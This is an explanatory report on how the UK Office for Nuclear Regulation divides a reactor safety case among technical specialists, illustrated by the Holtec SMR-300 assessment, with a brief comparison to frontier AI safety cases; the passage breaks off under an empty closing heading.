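# Dividing a Regulator's Safety Case Assessment Among Technical Specialists, in Nuclear Power and Frontier AI

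## What a safety case is and who assesses it

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. In Britain, the company legally responsible for the safety of a nuclear site, known as the duty holder, must write one for any operation there that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national nuclear regulator, examines the more significant cases and decides whether the company may go ahead. Specialists in different technical disciplines each assess part of a reactor's case, and a lead inspector combines their findings into one recommendation.

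ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that the duty holder, the company, writes and owns to show how it achieves and maintains nuclear safety. ONR, the regulator, reads the safety case, but says in the same announcement that it wants to help companies return their safety cases to their original purpose as working documents for people who run plant, and away from paperwork produced mainly to satisfy the regulator.

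### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), the ONR guide on how inspectors should examine what a company submits, divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are the objectives that the duty holder thinks the plant has to meet. Evidence is the raw information that supports the claims, such as calculations, test results and inspection records. Arguments explain why the evidence establishes the claims.

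The rest of this section uses a simplified example in which a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid, and with it the pumps that normally carry heat away from the core. The fuel still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, because the products of fission go on decaying inside it. The claim is that the fuel will stay cool enough to remain intact. The argument is that sensors will detect the loss of power, and software will drop the control rods and start two emergency pumps, each with its own diesel generator and each able to remove the heat alone. The argument also depends on the pipework holding the pressure and on the operators, who need do nothing for the first thirty minutes but must then open a valve to refill a water tank. The evidence consists of calculations of the core's heat output, pump test results, weld examination records, software test reports and simulator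 trials in which operating crews faced the same event.

If any one of these links fails, the claim may fail too. Two excellent pumps are no use if the pipe they share splits at a weld. Dallas tells inspectors to be careful with a case that offers a lot of evidence and little argument, or the reverse. When the argument is thin, a reader may find every test report in order and still be unable to say why the fuel stays cool.

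Developers and researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier AI safety case is the same kind of document: an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release to the public under stated conditions. A developer might claim, for instance, that its model will not give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and classifiers, would stop the novice from obtaining it. The evidence would come from tests of the model's capabilities and from experts' attempts to get past the safeguards. Biologists, security engineers and machine learning specialists would each be competent to judge some of that evidence, and a regulator would still have to decide whether to allow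 the release.

### Why the company has to make the argument

British law mostly sets safety goals for nuclear companies instead of telling them exactly what to build. A goal-based duty describes an outcome in qualitative terms, usually with some test of reasonableness, and lets the duty holder choose how to achieve it, whereas a prescriptive duty fixes a definite objective, such as a numerical dose limit, or the means of meeting it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is goal-based because it requires employers to protect their workers and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 adds site licences with 36 standard conditions. ONR notes in its guide to inspecting safety documentation that most of these conditions also set goals and leave the specifics to the duty holder. Licence Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case, which must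 demonstrate that an operation is safe and identify the limits within which it stays safe.

One reason for this approach is the variety of sites ONR regulates. TÜV UK (2022), a consultancy, argues that writing detailed rules for reactors, fuel factories, waste stores and defence sites would take too long and cost too much. The consultancy works in the industry and may favour the arrangement, but its point about variety is sound.

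The choice makes compliance harder to assess. An inspector can check a dose against a limit with little argument, but "reasonably practicable" requires somebody to argue that the plant meets the standard and somebody else to judge the argument. The duty holder is legally responsible for making the argument. If a submission is too muddled to show that the plant is safe, the company has not met its legal duty, and Dallas advises inspectors not to be shy of rejecting the submission. An inspector who repaired the argument would be taking over the company's legal responsibility.

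The goal is usually called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025) sets out the test as two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it? The company can reject a measure only if the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A sacrifice slightly greater than the benefit is not enough. The test comes from a coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), and the courts ultimately decide whether a company has met it.

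Most ALARP arguments are qualitative, but a company can support one with a cost-benefit analysis, and the arithmetic makes the test easier to see. Let *C* be the cost of a safety measure, *B* the money value of the harm that it would avert, and *f* a factor that expresses gross disproportion. On these figures the company has grounds to decline the measure only if

*C* > *f* × *B*.

The law does not set a value for *f*. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested that it might be as much as three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher. Suppose a second water tank would avert harm worth £200,000. The company could start to argue against the tank once it cost more than £400,000 if the factor were two, or more than £2 million if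 it were ten. ONR does not let this calculation decide the matter alone, and it does not consider whether a particular company can afford the measure.

When a hazard is familiar, companies and inspectors start from relevant good practice, which means practice already judged to meet the legal requirement in similar circumstances. "Good" means good enough to reduce the risk to ALARP. Best practice may go further than the law requires, and ONR does not normally ask for it. "Relevant" means that the practice fits the circumstances, which for ONR include considerations from other disciplines. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards, and finally an industry's unwritten habits. A company may depart from all of them if it can show that it meets the legal duty in another way. For a novel design,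 relevant good practice is only a starting point, and the company has to supply much more of the argument itself.

Whether a risk is ALARP is a separate question from how large it is. ONR uses nine numerical targets, each with a level above which it regards the risk as unacceptable and a lower level below which it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. A plant can be well below the lower level and still fail the legal requirement of ALARP because its owner has left some cheap improvement undone. A company may also have done everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk.

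Parts of this system are under revision. In 2025, a taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister found that nuclear regulation had become too complex and was not proportionate enough. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* reports that the taskforce asked the government to take over defining what level of risk is tolerable. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) reports that the government committed in March 2026 to all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations. By June, ONR had replaced two of its guides on safety cases with a single one, and it planned to update its Safety Assessment Principles, the main benchmarks for its inspectors, later in the year. The guides that describe how inspectors divide and combine their work date from 2022 and 2023, before the taskforce reported, so some of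 their details may change.

### The Office for Nuclear Regulation

The Energy Act 2013 formally established ONR as an independent regulator. Its remit covers nuclear safety, the security of civil nuclear sites, conventional health and safety on nuclear sites, the transport of radioactive material, and "safeguards", which in this field means keeping account of nuclear material so that none goes missing. It regulates 36 licensed sites, according to Hays Executive's *Deputy Chief Nuclear Inspector Candidate Brief* (2026), ranging from working reactors and fuel factories to sites being dismantled. Together with other British regulators, it also reviews new reactor designs before there is a project to build them at a specific site. This staged process is called generic design assessment, and the company behind the design is called the requesting party.

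ONR does all this with a fairly small staff. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) gives an average of 658 full-time equivalents over the year and a headcount of 679 on 31 March 2026. Both figures cover everyone on the payroll, including managers and support staff, so there must be somewhat fewer inspectors. ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) gives a budget of £110.8 million for the year.

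Dallas gives several reasons for an independent body to repeat work that a competent company has already done. Safety competes with cost, output and the project timetable for a company's limited resources, so even a well-meaning company may give it too little. People who have worked together on a design for years can also fall into groupthink. And a regulator that sees the whole industry may know of a better practice that one company has missed. Inspectors can come under pressure too. Dallas accepts that a company's deadline may affect how soon ONR takes up a case, but holds that it must not affect how widely or deeply ONR examines it.

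ONR is less clearly independent of government. Ministers announced in July 2026 that sponsorship of ONR would pass on 1 August from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and ONR's vision now includes "enabling innovation and growth". However, ONR's current understanding, set out in its ALARP guide, is that it has no lawful authority to count national considerations such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on" in its decisions.

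Permissioning is ONR's process for deciding whether a duty holder may start, change or continue an activity. ONR applies it in practice through hold points, which are stages in a project beyond which the duty holder may not proceed until ONR releases them. Some hold points are based on powers in the site licence, and a duty holder that ignores one commits an offence. Others are based on the duty holder's own arrangements for complying with its licence. These hold points have no statutory force of their own, but ONR can use its licence powers if the duty holder disregards them.

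### Four roles and one decision

ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023), its procedure for handling a company's request from submission to reply, names four roles. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), the more detailed guide for safety decisions, explains more clearly what the people in those roles do.

The lead inspector finds out what the company wants to do, decides which specialists ONR needs to consult, gathers their advice and recommends a decision. On some projects, a site inspector or project inspector does this job.

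A specialist inspector gives advice within one discipline, by assessing documents, inspecting the plant or both. Before starting, specialists must consider whether they have the qualifications and experience for the agreed scope. Outside contractors can contribute technical work, but an inspector must make the regulatory judgement.

The delivery lead, normally a more senior inspector, reviews the lead inspector's recommendation and accepts it or sends it back. The delegated authority is the person ONR has empowered to issue a licence instrument, the formal letter that gives a company permission. The same person can hold both roles.

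No single specialist can assess the whole safety case for the reactor that lost its grid connection. A specialist in reactor physics and accident analysis can judge whether the company has calculated the heat correctly. But a structural engineer has to judge whether the welds will hold, an expert in control systems whether the software will start the pumps, and a specialist in human performance whether a tired crew will open the right valve after thirty minutes. ONR therefore recruits from fields as far apart as civil engineering, human factors and cyber security. Yet ONR will give the company a single answer on whether the reactor may run.

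ALARP makes it harder to assemble that answer from separate opinions, because the company must consider the overall risk of the facility, and a measure that reduces one risk can create another. Suppose the control-systems specialist wants a more sensitive trigger for the emergency pumps. The pumps would be less likely to fail when needed but more likely to start unnecessarily, which strains the pipework and gives the operators a false alarm to deal with. The specialist can judge the first effect but may not be competent to judge the effects on the pipework and the operators. ONR tells its inspectors to work together across disciplines so that their judgements are balanced, but the recommendation still comes from a lead inspector who cannot personally check most of the technical advice behind it.

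## How a reactor safety case is divided among specialists

ONR's assessment of a small American reactor, the Holtec SMR-300, shows in detail how the regulator divides the work. The SMR-300 is a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a steam generator. Each unit would produce about 320 megawatts of electricity. Holtec, the requesting party, wants the reactor to need no operator action for 72 hours after a fault, so the design relies mostly on passive systems, which move heat by natural forces such as convection instead of pumps.

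ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Holtec SMR-300* (2026) summarises the second step of the assessment, which began in August 2024. At this step, inspectors look for any flaw serious enough to stop ONR from permitting construction. They sample the case, concentrating on the most significant, novel or hazardous parts. They found no such flaw, but raised 14 regulatory observations, which are formal records of potential shortfalls that the company must resolve. The design was still at an early stage, so many of these observations concern missing analysis or unproven methods.

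### The 21 topics

ONR assessed the case under 21 technical topics and wrote a separate report on each.

| Topic | What the specialist judges |
|---|---|
| Fault studies and severe accident analysis | Which faults could occur, whether the plant could withstand them, and what would happen if the core melted |
| Probabilistic safety analysis | How likely combinations of failures are to damage the core or release radioactivity |
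| Fuel and core | How the fuel and the chain reaction behave |
| Chemistry | How the coolant's chemistry affects the plant and the movement of radioactivity |
| Structural integrity | Whether metal vessels and pipes will hold |
| Mechanical engineering | Whether pumps, valves, ventilation and other machinery will work |
| Civil engineering | Whether buildings and other large structures will stand |
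| Electrical engineering | Whether equipment will have the power it needs |
| Control and instrumentation | Whether sensors and control systems will detect a fault and respond |
| Human factors | Whether people can do what the safety case requires of them |
| Internal hazards | Fires, floods and other dangers that start inside the plant |
| External hazards | Earthquakes, extreme weather, aircraft impact and other outside dangers |
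| Fire safety | Whether people can escape from a fire |
| Radiological protection | Radiation doses to workers and the public |
| Nuclear liabilities regulation | Plans for radioactive waste, spent fuel and dismantling |
| Nuclear site health and safety | Ordinary workplace dangers, including those of construction |
| Management for safety and quality assurance | Whether the company's organisation and procedures can produce a sound design |
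| Physical security | Whether barriers, alarms and guards can stop an intruder |
| Sabotage, target analysis and review | Which parts of the plant a saboteur would have to reach to cause a serious release |
| Cyber security | Whether computer systems and sensitive information can withstand an attack |
| Safeguards | Whether the operator can account for its nuclear material |

The Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor, completed the same step in July 2024. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024) also lists 21 topics, of which 17 match those in the Holtec assessment. ONR has renamed two of the 17, changing "conventional health and safety" to "nuclear site health and safety" and "life fire safety" to "fire safety".

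The other four topics differ. For Rolls-Royce, ONR wrote separate reports on fault studies and severe accident analysis, which it combined for Holtec. It wrote one security report for Rolls-Royce and three for Holtec. Only the Rolls-Royce list includes a "project assessment", which is not a technical discipline. The totals match only because Holtec's two extra security reports make up for the combined report and the missing project assessment.

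### Fault studies

A fault studies specialist asks what could go wrong in the reactor and whether its safety systems would prevent serious harm. The company lists initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power, and prepares a fault schedule, a table that pairs each fault with the systems that protect against it. Computer simulations predict the temperature and pressure inside the reactor as a fault develops, and experiments test whether the simulations are reliable.

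Most of this work is design basis analysis, in which engineers make deliberately pessimistic assumptions and check that the safety systems would still be adequate. Severe accident analysis covers what happens if those systems fail and the core is damaged.

Holtec took its list of initiating events mainly from reactors with similar technology. ONR's inspectors could think of further events, missing from the list, that arise from the SMR-300's novel features. Such gaps are predictable in a borrowed list, because the older reactors did not have the new equipment.

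The fault studies volume of ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Holtec SMR-300* (2025) gives a more specific example. A reactor needs a second way to stop the chain reaction in case the control rods fail to drop. Rolls-Royce proposes to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons. The inspector considered Holtec's proposed method novel, and Holtec did not supply enough evidence to show that the risk was likely to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Holtec still had to make the case for the method, though the inspector did not conclude that it would fail.

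### Human factors

Human factors specialists ask whether people can do what the safety case requires of them, with the time, information and equipment they would have. Typical evidence includes a list of every human action that affects safety, an analysis of each task, control room layouts, simulator trials and estimates of how often people make particular mistakes.

These specialists still have work to do on a reactor that needs no operator for 72 hours, because people would maintain and test it. A technician who left the wrong valve closed could disable a passive cooling system long before anyone needed it. The SMR-300 also has one control room for two reactors, so the same crew might have to deal with a fault in one while running the other.

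ONR found that Holtec had not systematically identified the human actions that affect safety. In ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Human Factors*, the inspector accepted that Holtec knew about the gaps in its work and would address them later, and that it had not ruled out options for reducing the risk. This judgement concerns Holtec's intentions and the flexibility of its design, so it gives no assurance that a crew could run the finished plant safely.

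### Structural integrity

Structural integrity inspectors mainly assess whether metal vessels and pipes will hold throughout the life of the plant. They examine the choice of materials, calculations of stress and cracking, manufacturing records, weld examinations and predictions of how the metal will age.

The most demanding component is the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container around the core. Holtec intends the plant's non-replaceable parts to last 80 years. Over that time, neutrons from the core make the vessel's steel more brittle, so a crack that would have been harmless in new steel could spread suddenly.

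Engineers assess this danger by assuming that the vessel contains a crack and calculating the stress intensity at its tip. The stress intensity rises with the stress in the metal and with the square root of the crack's length. It must stay below the toughness of the steel, which is lower when the steel is cold or has been irradiated. A sudden flow of cold water into a hot vessel is a severe test because it stresses the steel while cooling it.

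One of the 14 observations concerns Holtec's method for assessing brittle fracture and the vessel's design life, and another concerns how it accounted for ageing when choosing materials. Holtec had no SMR-300 vessel for ONR to inspect, so at this stage the specialist could only judge the company's methods and plans.

### Control and instrumentation

Control and instrumentation specialists assess the sensors that measure conditions in the plant, the computers or circuits that interpret the measurements, and the signals that start pumps or open valves. They check whether these systems will respond correctly to a fault, and whether a failure in one could disable another. Their evidence includes diagrams of how the systems connect, specifications, reliability figures and comparisons with engineering standards.

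ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Holtec SMR-300* (2025) also has a volume on this topic. One finding concerns the instruments that operators would use to monitor the plant after an accident. Holtec had divided these between the reactor's main safety system and its ordinary control system instead of giving them a separate system. It acknowledged that this was not relevant good practice in Britain and promised to review the arrangement, including what would happen if the main safety system were unavailable after an accident.

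### Physical and cyber security

Attacks, unlike equipment failures, are deliberate. An attacker looks for the weakest point and may strike several places at once. Security specialists therefore need a description of the attacker before they can judge any defence. They call this description the design basis threat, and the British government sets it for the country's nuclear sites.

The sabotage specialist uses the threat to judge whether the company has identified the plant's vital areas, the places it must protect to prevent an unacceptable release of radioactivity. The physical security specialist then examines the layers of protection around them. Site plans, alarm systems and guarding arrangements should show how the company would deter, detect and delay an intruder, and who would respond. The specialist also considers insiders, who may already be allowed past the barriers.

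For cyber security, Holtec supplied a method for identifying the plant's computer systems, dividing them into zones, mapping the connections between the zones and choosing protections. ONR judged this method adequate for an early design.

Holtec did not have access to the British design basis threat and used a substitute. ONR accepted the company's method for finding vital areas but said Holtec would have to repeat the analysis with the British threat if it took the design forward in the UK. A sound method can still give the wrong answer if it assumes the wrong attackers, because a wall that delays two people with hand tools may not delay six with explosives. ONR's cyber security report records that Holtec has agreed to use the British threat in future security assessments.

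### Three ways to divide the work

The 21 topics divide the reactor in different ways. Some cover a class of equipment, some cover a method that is applied to all the equipment, and some cover an adversary or an organisation. This grouping is an interpretation of the topic list and does not come from ONR.

Structural integrity, civil engineering, mechanical engineering, electrical engineering, and control and instrumentation each cover a class of equipment. Fuel and core belongs with them, and so does chemistry if the coolant counts as part of the plant. A civil engineer can judge an unusual wall without knowing every accident that might occur behind it. Holtec plans to use steel modules strengthened with concrete, and ONR asks it in one observation to justify the design method. In ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Electrical Engineering*, the inspector similarly considered the standards and analysis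 methods that Holtec would use for the detailed design of the power systems.

Specialists in fault studies, probabilistic safety analysis and human factors each apply a method to the whole plant. A probabilistic analyst may combine a pump's failure rate, a valve's failure rate and an operator's error rate in one calculation, although other specialists know more about each. Holtec had not finished its probabilistic analysis for the SMR-300, so it submitted parts of the analysis for the SMR-160, the smaller design it evolved from. ONR accepted that the older work applied to some types of accident, but not to severe accidents or internal hazards. Specialists in internal and external hazards also look across the plant, because a flood or a heatwave can affect many kinds of equipment together.

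The security topics concern an adversary, and management for safety and quality assurance concerns an organisation. ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Management for Safety and Quality Assurance* reports that Holtec relied on its designers' expertise to identify the requirements that applied to their work, and had no systematic process for keeping track of them. ONR considered this suitable for a concept or a simple system but not for a reactor design as it matures, and its inspector raised the problem as a potential shortfall. A pump expert who found nothing wrong with any individual pump could still miss this weakness. Safeguards also depends largely on an organisation, because the operator has to keep accurate records of its nuclear material.

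A few topics fit the grouping less well. Nuclear liabilities regulation covers the plant's waste and eventual dismantling. Fire safety, nuclear site health and safety, and radiological protection each concern a type of harm. At one possible site, beside the lake at Trawsfynydd in Wales, the public's radiation dose from ingestion would exceed the legal limit by Holtec's own figures. This would result from the combination of routine discharges and that particular lake, without any equipment failing, which is why someone has to assess doses as a separate subject.

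Combining several kinds of division helps prevent gaps in the assessment. If ONR divided the reactor only by equipment, no specialist would be responsible for working out what happens when a pump, a valve and an operator all fail during the same fault. If it divided the work only by method, it might have an excellent model of the accident but no specialist competent to judge whether a weld would survive it. In the fault studies volume of ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls Royce SMR* (2024), the inspector describes working with most of the other technical disciplines to gain confidence that safety equipment could do what the fault analysis assumed.

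The same volume shows how one design choice can concern several specialists. Many pressurised water reactors dissolve boron in their coolant to help control the chain reaction, but Rolls-Royce plans to do without it in normal operation. The fault studies specialist examined how this would affect sudden rises in power, the fuel and core specialist examined the core design, and a chemistry specialist examined the effects on the coolant and the movement of radioactivity through the plant. The Environment Agency, a separate regulator, dealt with the waste.

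### Chapters, legal purposes and staff

An ONR specialist draws on several parts of a safety case, although its chapters often have similar titles to ONR's topics. Holtec's safety case has a chapter on instrumentation and control, but the inspector for that topic also used the chapters on the general design, the structure of the company's argument and ALARP, along with separate descriptions of the main control systems. The fault studies inspector cites 36 documents from the case.

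Not every chapter has its own specialist, either. Holtec wrote a chapter summarising its ALARP argument, but ALARP is not one of the 21 topics. When Holtec said it wanted to count the benefits of building the same design in several countries, ONR consulted its internal ALARP Working Group. The group accepted that these benefits could form part of an ALARP argument. It advised treating them conservatively, because they are hard to measure and would disappear if Holtec never built the international fleet.

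ONR's legal purposes are broader than its specialisms, and all except transport apply to a generic design assessment. Most of the 21 topics serve nuclear safety, and some work serves more than one purpose. For example, the control and instrumentation inspector's scope included "cyber security for safety". A hacker who disables a safety system creates both a security and a safety problem.

A specialism does not always have its own team or inspector. For Holtec, one inspector prepared separate assessment plans for fault studies and severe accident analysis, then wrote a single report on both. Assessment group leads, who are managers responsible for more than one topic, wrote the summary of the whole assessment. Inspectors can also consult ONR's heads of profession on difficult questions in a discipline.

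The boundaries between topics are partly administrative choices. For a pump that circulates the reactor's coolant, a mechanical engineer can judge whether the pump will keep turning, and a structural integrity specialist can judge whether its casing will hold the pressure. ONR wrote separate reports on these two subjects for both Holtec and Rolls-Royce, but a regulator could just as sensibly assign them to one group. That group would find it easier to consider the whole pump, but its inspectors might know less about either subject. ONR made similar choices when it merged fault studies with severe accident analysis and split security into three topics.

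### Who judges the software that trips a reactor?

Tripping a reactor means stopping its chain reaction quickly, usually by letting the control rods fall into the core. In the SMR-300, software in the main safety system determines when to trip the reactor. The system has four channels of sensors and two divisions, which are duplicate sets of processing equipment. Each division receives measurements from all four channels and triggers a trip if at least two indicate a problem, so one faulty sensor can't cause a trip or prevent one. Either division can trip the reactor alone, and a separate backup system should act if the main system fails. A third system controls the plant in normal operation.

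The fault studies specialist judges which faults should cause a trip and how important the trip function is to safety. That importance affects the software because ONR expects stricter engineering standards for equipment with more important functions. Holtec had not completed its fault analysis, so the control and instrumentation inspector had to estimate each system's importance. The inspector expected the main safety system to be in Class 1 (the highest), the backup in Class 2 and the normal control system in Class 3.

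The control and instrumentation inspector assessed whether the systems would work when needed and found that they were not independent enough. All three used software from the same manufacturer. The backup took all its measurements from sensors it shared with the main system, and the signals reached it through the main system's equipment. A failure in that equipment could leave all three systems without the information they needed. The inspector raised two observations, and ONR's records link one, on the control systems, to the separate observation about Holtec's unfinished fault analysis. Holtec has since decided to build the backup from simple hardware without a computer, but did not finish the new design in time for ONR to assess it.

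This lack of independence also affects the probabilistic safety analyst's calculations. Holtec expects to claim that the main system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands and the backup no more than once in 1,000. If their failures were independent, the probability of both failing on the same demand would be

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷,

or one in ten million. Suppose instead that one in ten of the main system's failures also disabled the backup. The probability of losing both would then be at least

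0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times higher. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a probabilistic analyst cannot just multiply the two reliability figures. Holtec's treatment of failures with a common cause was among the weaknesses that ONR found in its probabilistic methods.

Other specialists judge the conditions in which the software has to work. The normal control system can send data to the main safety system, so the control and instrumentation inspector considered whether a fault could spread through the connection. The safety system checks incoming messages and discards invalid ones, and the inspector thought Holtec could probably justify the arrangement. The cyber security specialist had to consider whether an attacker could send a malicious message by the same route. Human factors specialists look at the displays and manual controls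 in the control room. The electrical specialist judges the computers' power supply, the mechanical specialist judges the ventilation that cools them, and the management specialist judges whether Holtec controls design changes properly.

Sometimes two disciplines have to agree on what a rule means. ONR expects a safety system to work despite any single failure, but its principle refers to a "random" failure, such as a worn-out component. A software error is systematic, because it comes from a mistake in the design and will recur under the same conditions. The distinction mattered for Holtec's SMR-300 because, if one division of the main system had already failed, an undetected fault in the other could prevent a trip. International guidance does not limit the rule to random failures, so the inspector consulted ONR's heads of profession for fault studies and for control and instrumentation.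 They agreed that Holtec would have to consider software errors too.

The control and instrumentation inspector did not assess whether the software platform itself was good enough for a reactor, because Holtec was still researching how to demonstrate this and did not intend to submit the results during the generic design assessment.

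## How a specialist inspector reaches a judgement

The ONR inspector who assessed the SMR-300's metal vessels and pipes worked from design documents, early calculations and Holtec's answers to questions. The inspector reported the outcome in ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Structural Integrity* (2025). The general method comes from Dallas, who describes the steps from agreeing the scope of an assessment to rating the company's work.

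### Scope and competence

Dallas tells inspectors to establish why ONR wants an assessment, which parts of the case it covers and where other specialists' work begins. The reason matters because ONR usually has a particular decision to make. If a company wants to restart a reactor after a repair, even an excellent review of its twenty-year maintenance strategy might not help ONR decide whether to allow the restart.

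For the SMR-300, the inspector wrote a detailed plan before Step 2 began and shared it with Holtec. The plan covered the structure of Holtec's argument about metal components, the basis for designing the most important ones, and the methods for checking those designs. The reactor's design was too immature for the inspector to complete all of the planned assessment. The inspector could assess Holtec's approach to designing the reactor pressure vessel and the steel containment around the reactor, but only the concepts for the steam generator, the main coolant pipes and the pressuriser, which keeps the coolant at high pressure.

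Inspectors who are not competent to do all of the agreed work must seek advice. ONR sometimes hires outside contractors, who may inform an inspector's judgement but cannot make a regulatory decision. This keeps the decision with somebody who is independent of the duty holder and may have to defend the judgement in court or at a public inquiry. The rule works only if the inspector understands the contractor's work well enough to disagree with it, because otherwise the contractor has in effect made the decision. The structural integrity inspector used no contractors on the SMR-300 and instead took advice from ONR's own metallurgists and fuel and core specialists.

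ONR normally expects the duty holder's safety committees and independent reviewers to have reviewed a submission before an inspector assesses it. If time is short, the inspector can start before they finish, but the final assessment must be based on the version the duty holder has approved.

### Forming expectations before reading

Dallas advises inspectors to read little or none of the documentation before working out which subjects the safety case should address, what the law requires and what counts as relevant good practice. They should then sample the company's work in detail, and revisit these expectations as they understand the case better.

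The main benefit of forming a picture of the plant before reading the submission is that it exposes omissions. A reader can confirm that every statement in a company's pipe inspection plan is accurate and still not notice that the plan leaves out the pipes under the floor. An inspector who had already thought of those pipes would look for them. Dallas warns that omissions are often the most serious shortcomings in a submission. The exercise also reveals the company's unstated assumptions, because they appear as differences between its picture of the plant and the inspector's.

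For example, when the inspector asked about Holtec's claim that the SMR-300 could run for 80 years, Holtec gave four supporting arguments. It would use proven materials from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) design code and follow the code's inspection requirements. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, had reached helpful conclusions about operating experience. And the American nuclear regulator had recently extended some reactors' licences to 80 years.

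The inspector already expected a strategy for managing ageing at the design stage, which would identify how each important component could deteriorate and use that knowledge to choose its material. Holtec had not produced one, so the inspector judged the four arguments insufficient and raised a regulatory observation. A reader without that expectation might have found the arguments reassuring.

The inspector found a similar gap in the justification for the steam generator. Holtec chose a type with long, straight tubes, partly because of American experience with it. In several American plants, however, such tubes vibrated excessively and wore out, and the owners had to replace the steam generators early. Holtec's specification called for a vibration analysis, but its safety justification did not explicitly mention these failures. Holtec does not plan to replace the steam generator during the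 plant's 80 years, so the inspector considered the claimed life challenging and the justification incomplete.

### Where the expectations come from

Inspectors work from written guidance. ONR lists more than 70 technical assessment guides for them, on subjects from lifting operations to computer-based safety systems, although more than 30 are past their review dates. The guides expand on the Safety Assessment Principles, of which 33 concern metal components. ONR publishes the guides so that companies can see what it expects, but they are not prescriptive. Because the guides are public, a company can write a section under every expected heading without having much to put there, so the inspector still has to judge the content.

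The structural integrity specialists' guide, ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), tells inspectors to begin by considering what would happen if a component failed. A leak from a pipe inside a second sealed container may do little harm. If a large reactor's pressure vessel burst, the release of radioactivity would almost certainly be unacceptable, and there may be no other system to contain it. The consequences determine how widely and deeply the inspector needs to look.

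For a component like the vessel, the company usually has to argue that failure is so unlikely that ONR can discount it. ONR's numerical targets become stricter in proportion to the harm, so an accident with a release 100 times larger would have to be 100 times less frequent. Probability calculations give only limited help, because nobody has operated enough vessels for long enough to measure a failure rate that low. ONR therefore relies mainly on established engineering practice, and for these components it expects more than compliance with a design code. The extra measures include independent surveillance of manufacture, proof that the inspection methods can find the cracks that matter, repeat inspections and direct tests of the metal.

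Holtec proposed measures of this kind, and the inspector judged them appropriate, but Holtec had not yet applied them to the design. It was entitled to leave that work until after Step 2.

Prepared expectations have gaps. ONR acknowledges that it developed its guidance on the most reliable components while assessing submissions from a single experienced company. It left some of its expectations implicit and had to explain them more fully when new reactor developers arrived. An inspector who assumes that everyone knows what a good case contains may mistake a newcomer's ignorance of a convention for a weakness in the plant. Prepared expectations will also omit any danger that neither the company nor the inspector has thought of.

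Novel equipment is harder to judge. In most pressurised water reactors, the containment is a dry shell. The steel containment of Holtec's SMR-300 would also support a large permanent store of cooling water, and the inspector knew of no similar design and no design code that directly applied. The inspector had to base expectations on other sources, including experience with ordinary industrial storage tanks. Those tanks corrode mainly at the base and the lowest part of the wall, and the same parts of the SMR-300's containment might be the hardest to inspect visually. Holtec had made only a small allowance for corrosion and was relying heavily on a protective coating.

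### Sampling and the deep thin slice

An inspector can seldom read a whole safety case and seldom needs to. Dallas recommends looking broadly at the main claims and arguments, then studying the most significant, novel or uncertain parts more closely. Some samples should also come from less significant areas. For the SMR-300, the inspector concentrated on components whose failure would be intolerable and on departures from usual practice, such as the vessel's steel, the combined steam generator and pressuriser, and the main coolant pipes, which are made of an unusual steel with a stainless lining.

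Dallas particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", in which an inspector examines a narrow subject in great detail. For example, the inspector might take one weld and trace the claim about its strength through several layers of references, from a stress calculation to the data on the metal and then to the laboratory that tested it. If the calculation relied on an out-of-date source, the calculations for other welds may have the same problem, because the same company probably used the same procedures, and often the same people, for the rest of the plant.

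The inspector's work on the reactor vessel followed this pattern, although the report does not call it a deep thin slice. Holtec claimed that the vessel would last 80 years and that its steel was a proven material. It supported this with a page of guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute, which defined proven materials as those that had worked in existing reactors under the same exposure conditions. The proposed steel was common in other equipment, but Holtec supplied no evidence that anyone had used it in a reactor vessel, where neutrons from the core would strike it for decades. The inspector therefore treated the steel as novel for this purpose.

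The next, more detailed question was how brittle the steel would become. Holtec planned to predict this with two standard formulas, which engineers had derived from tests on other steels. The formulas include the main elements in the alloy, but not its microscopic structure or the way it was made. Holtec's steel could undergo a cooler heat treatment than the usual vessel steel, which might leave it with a different structure and less resistance to fracture. The formulas might then underestimate how much it would weaken. The ASME code also required additional tests before engineers could apply its standard fracture curve to this steel, and Holtec had not shown how it would meet that requirement.

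Even the expected neutron exposure was for a different reactor, the smaller SMR-160. Holtec had calculated that after 80 years its vessel wall would have absorbed about as many neutrons as a larger reactor's would in 60. The SMR-300 is more powerful and will probably expose its vessel to more neutrons unless Holtec changes the design. The inspector accepted the figures as a possible route to an 80-year life, but not as proof of one, and raised an observation about the vessel's steel.

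A broad survey would probably have recorded, correctly, that Holtec had selected a material from a recognised code, limited the impurities that make steel brittle and planned to monitor the vessel in service. The inspector found the problem only by asking what "proven" meant.

### What a small sample can find

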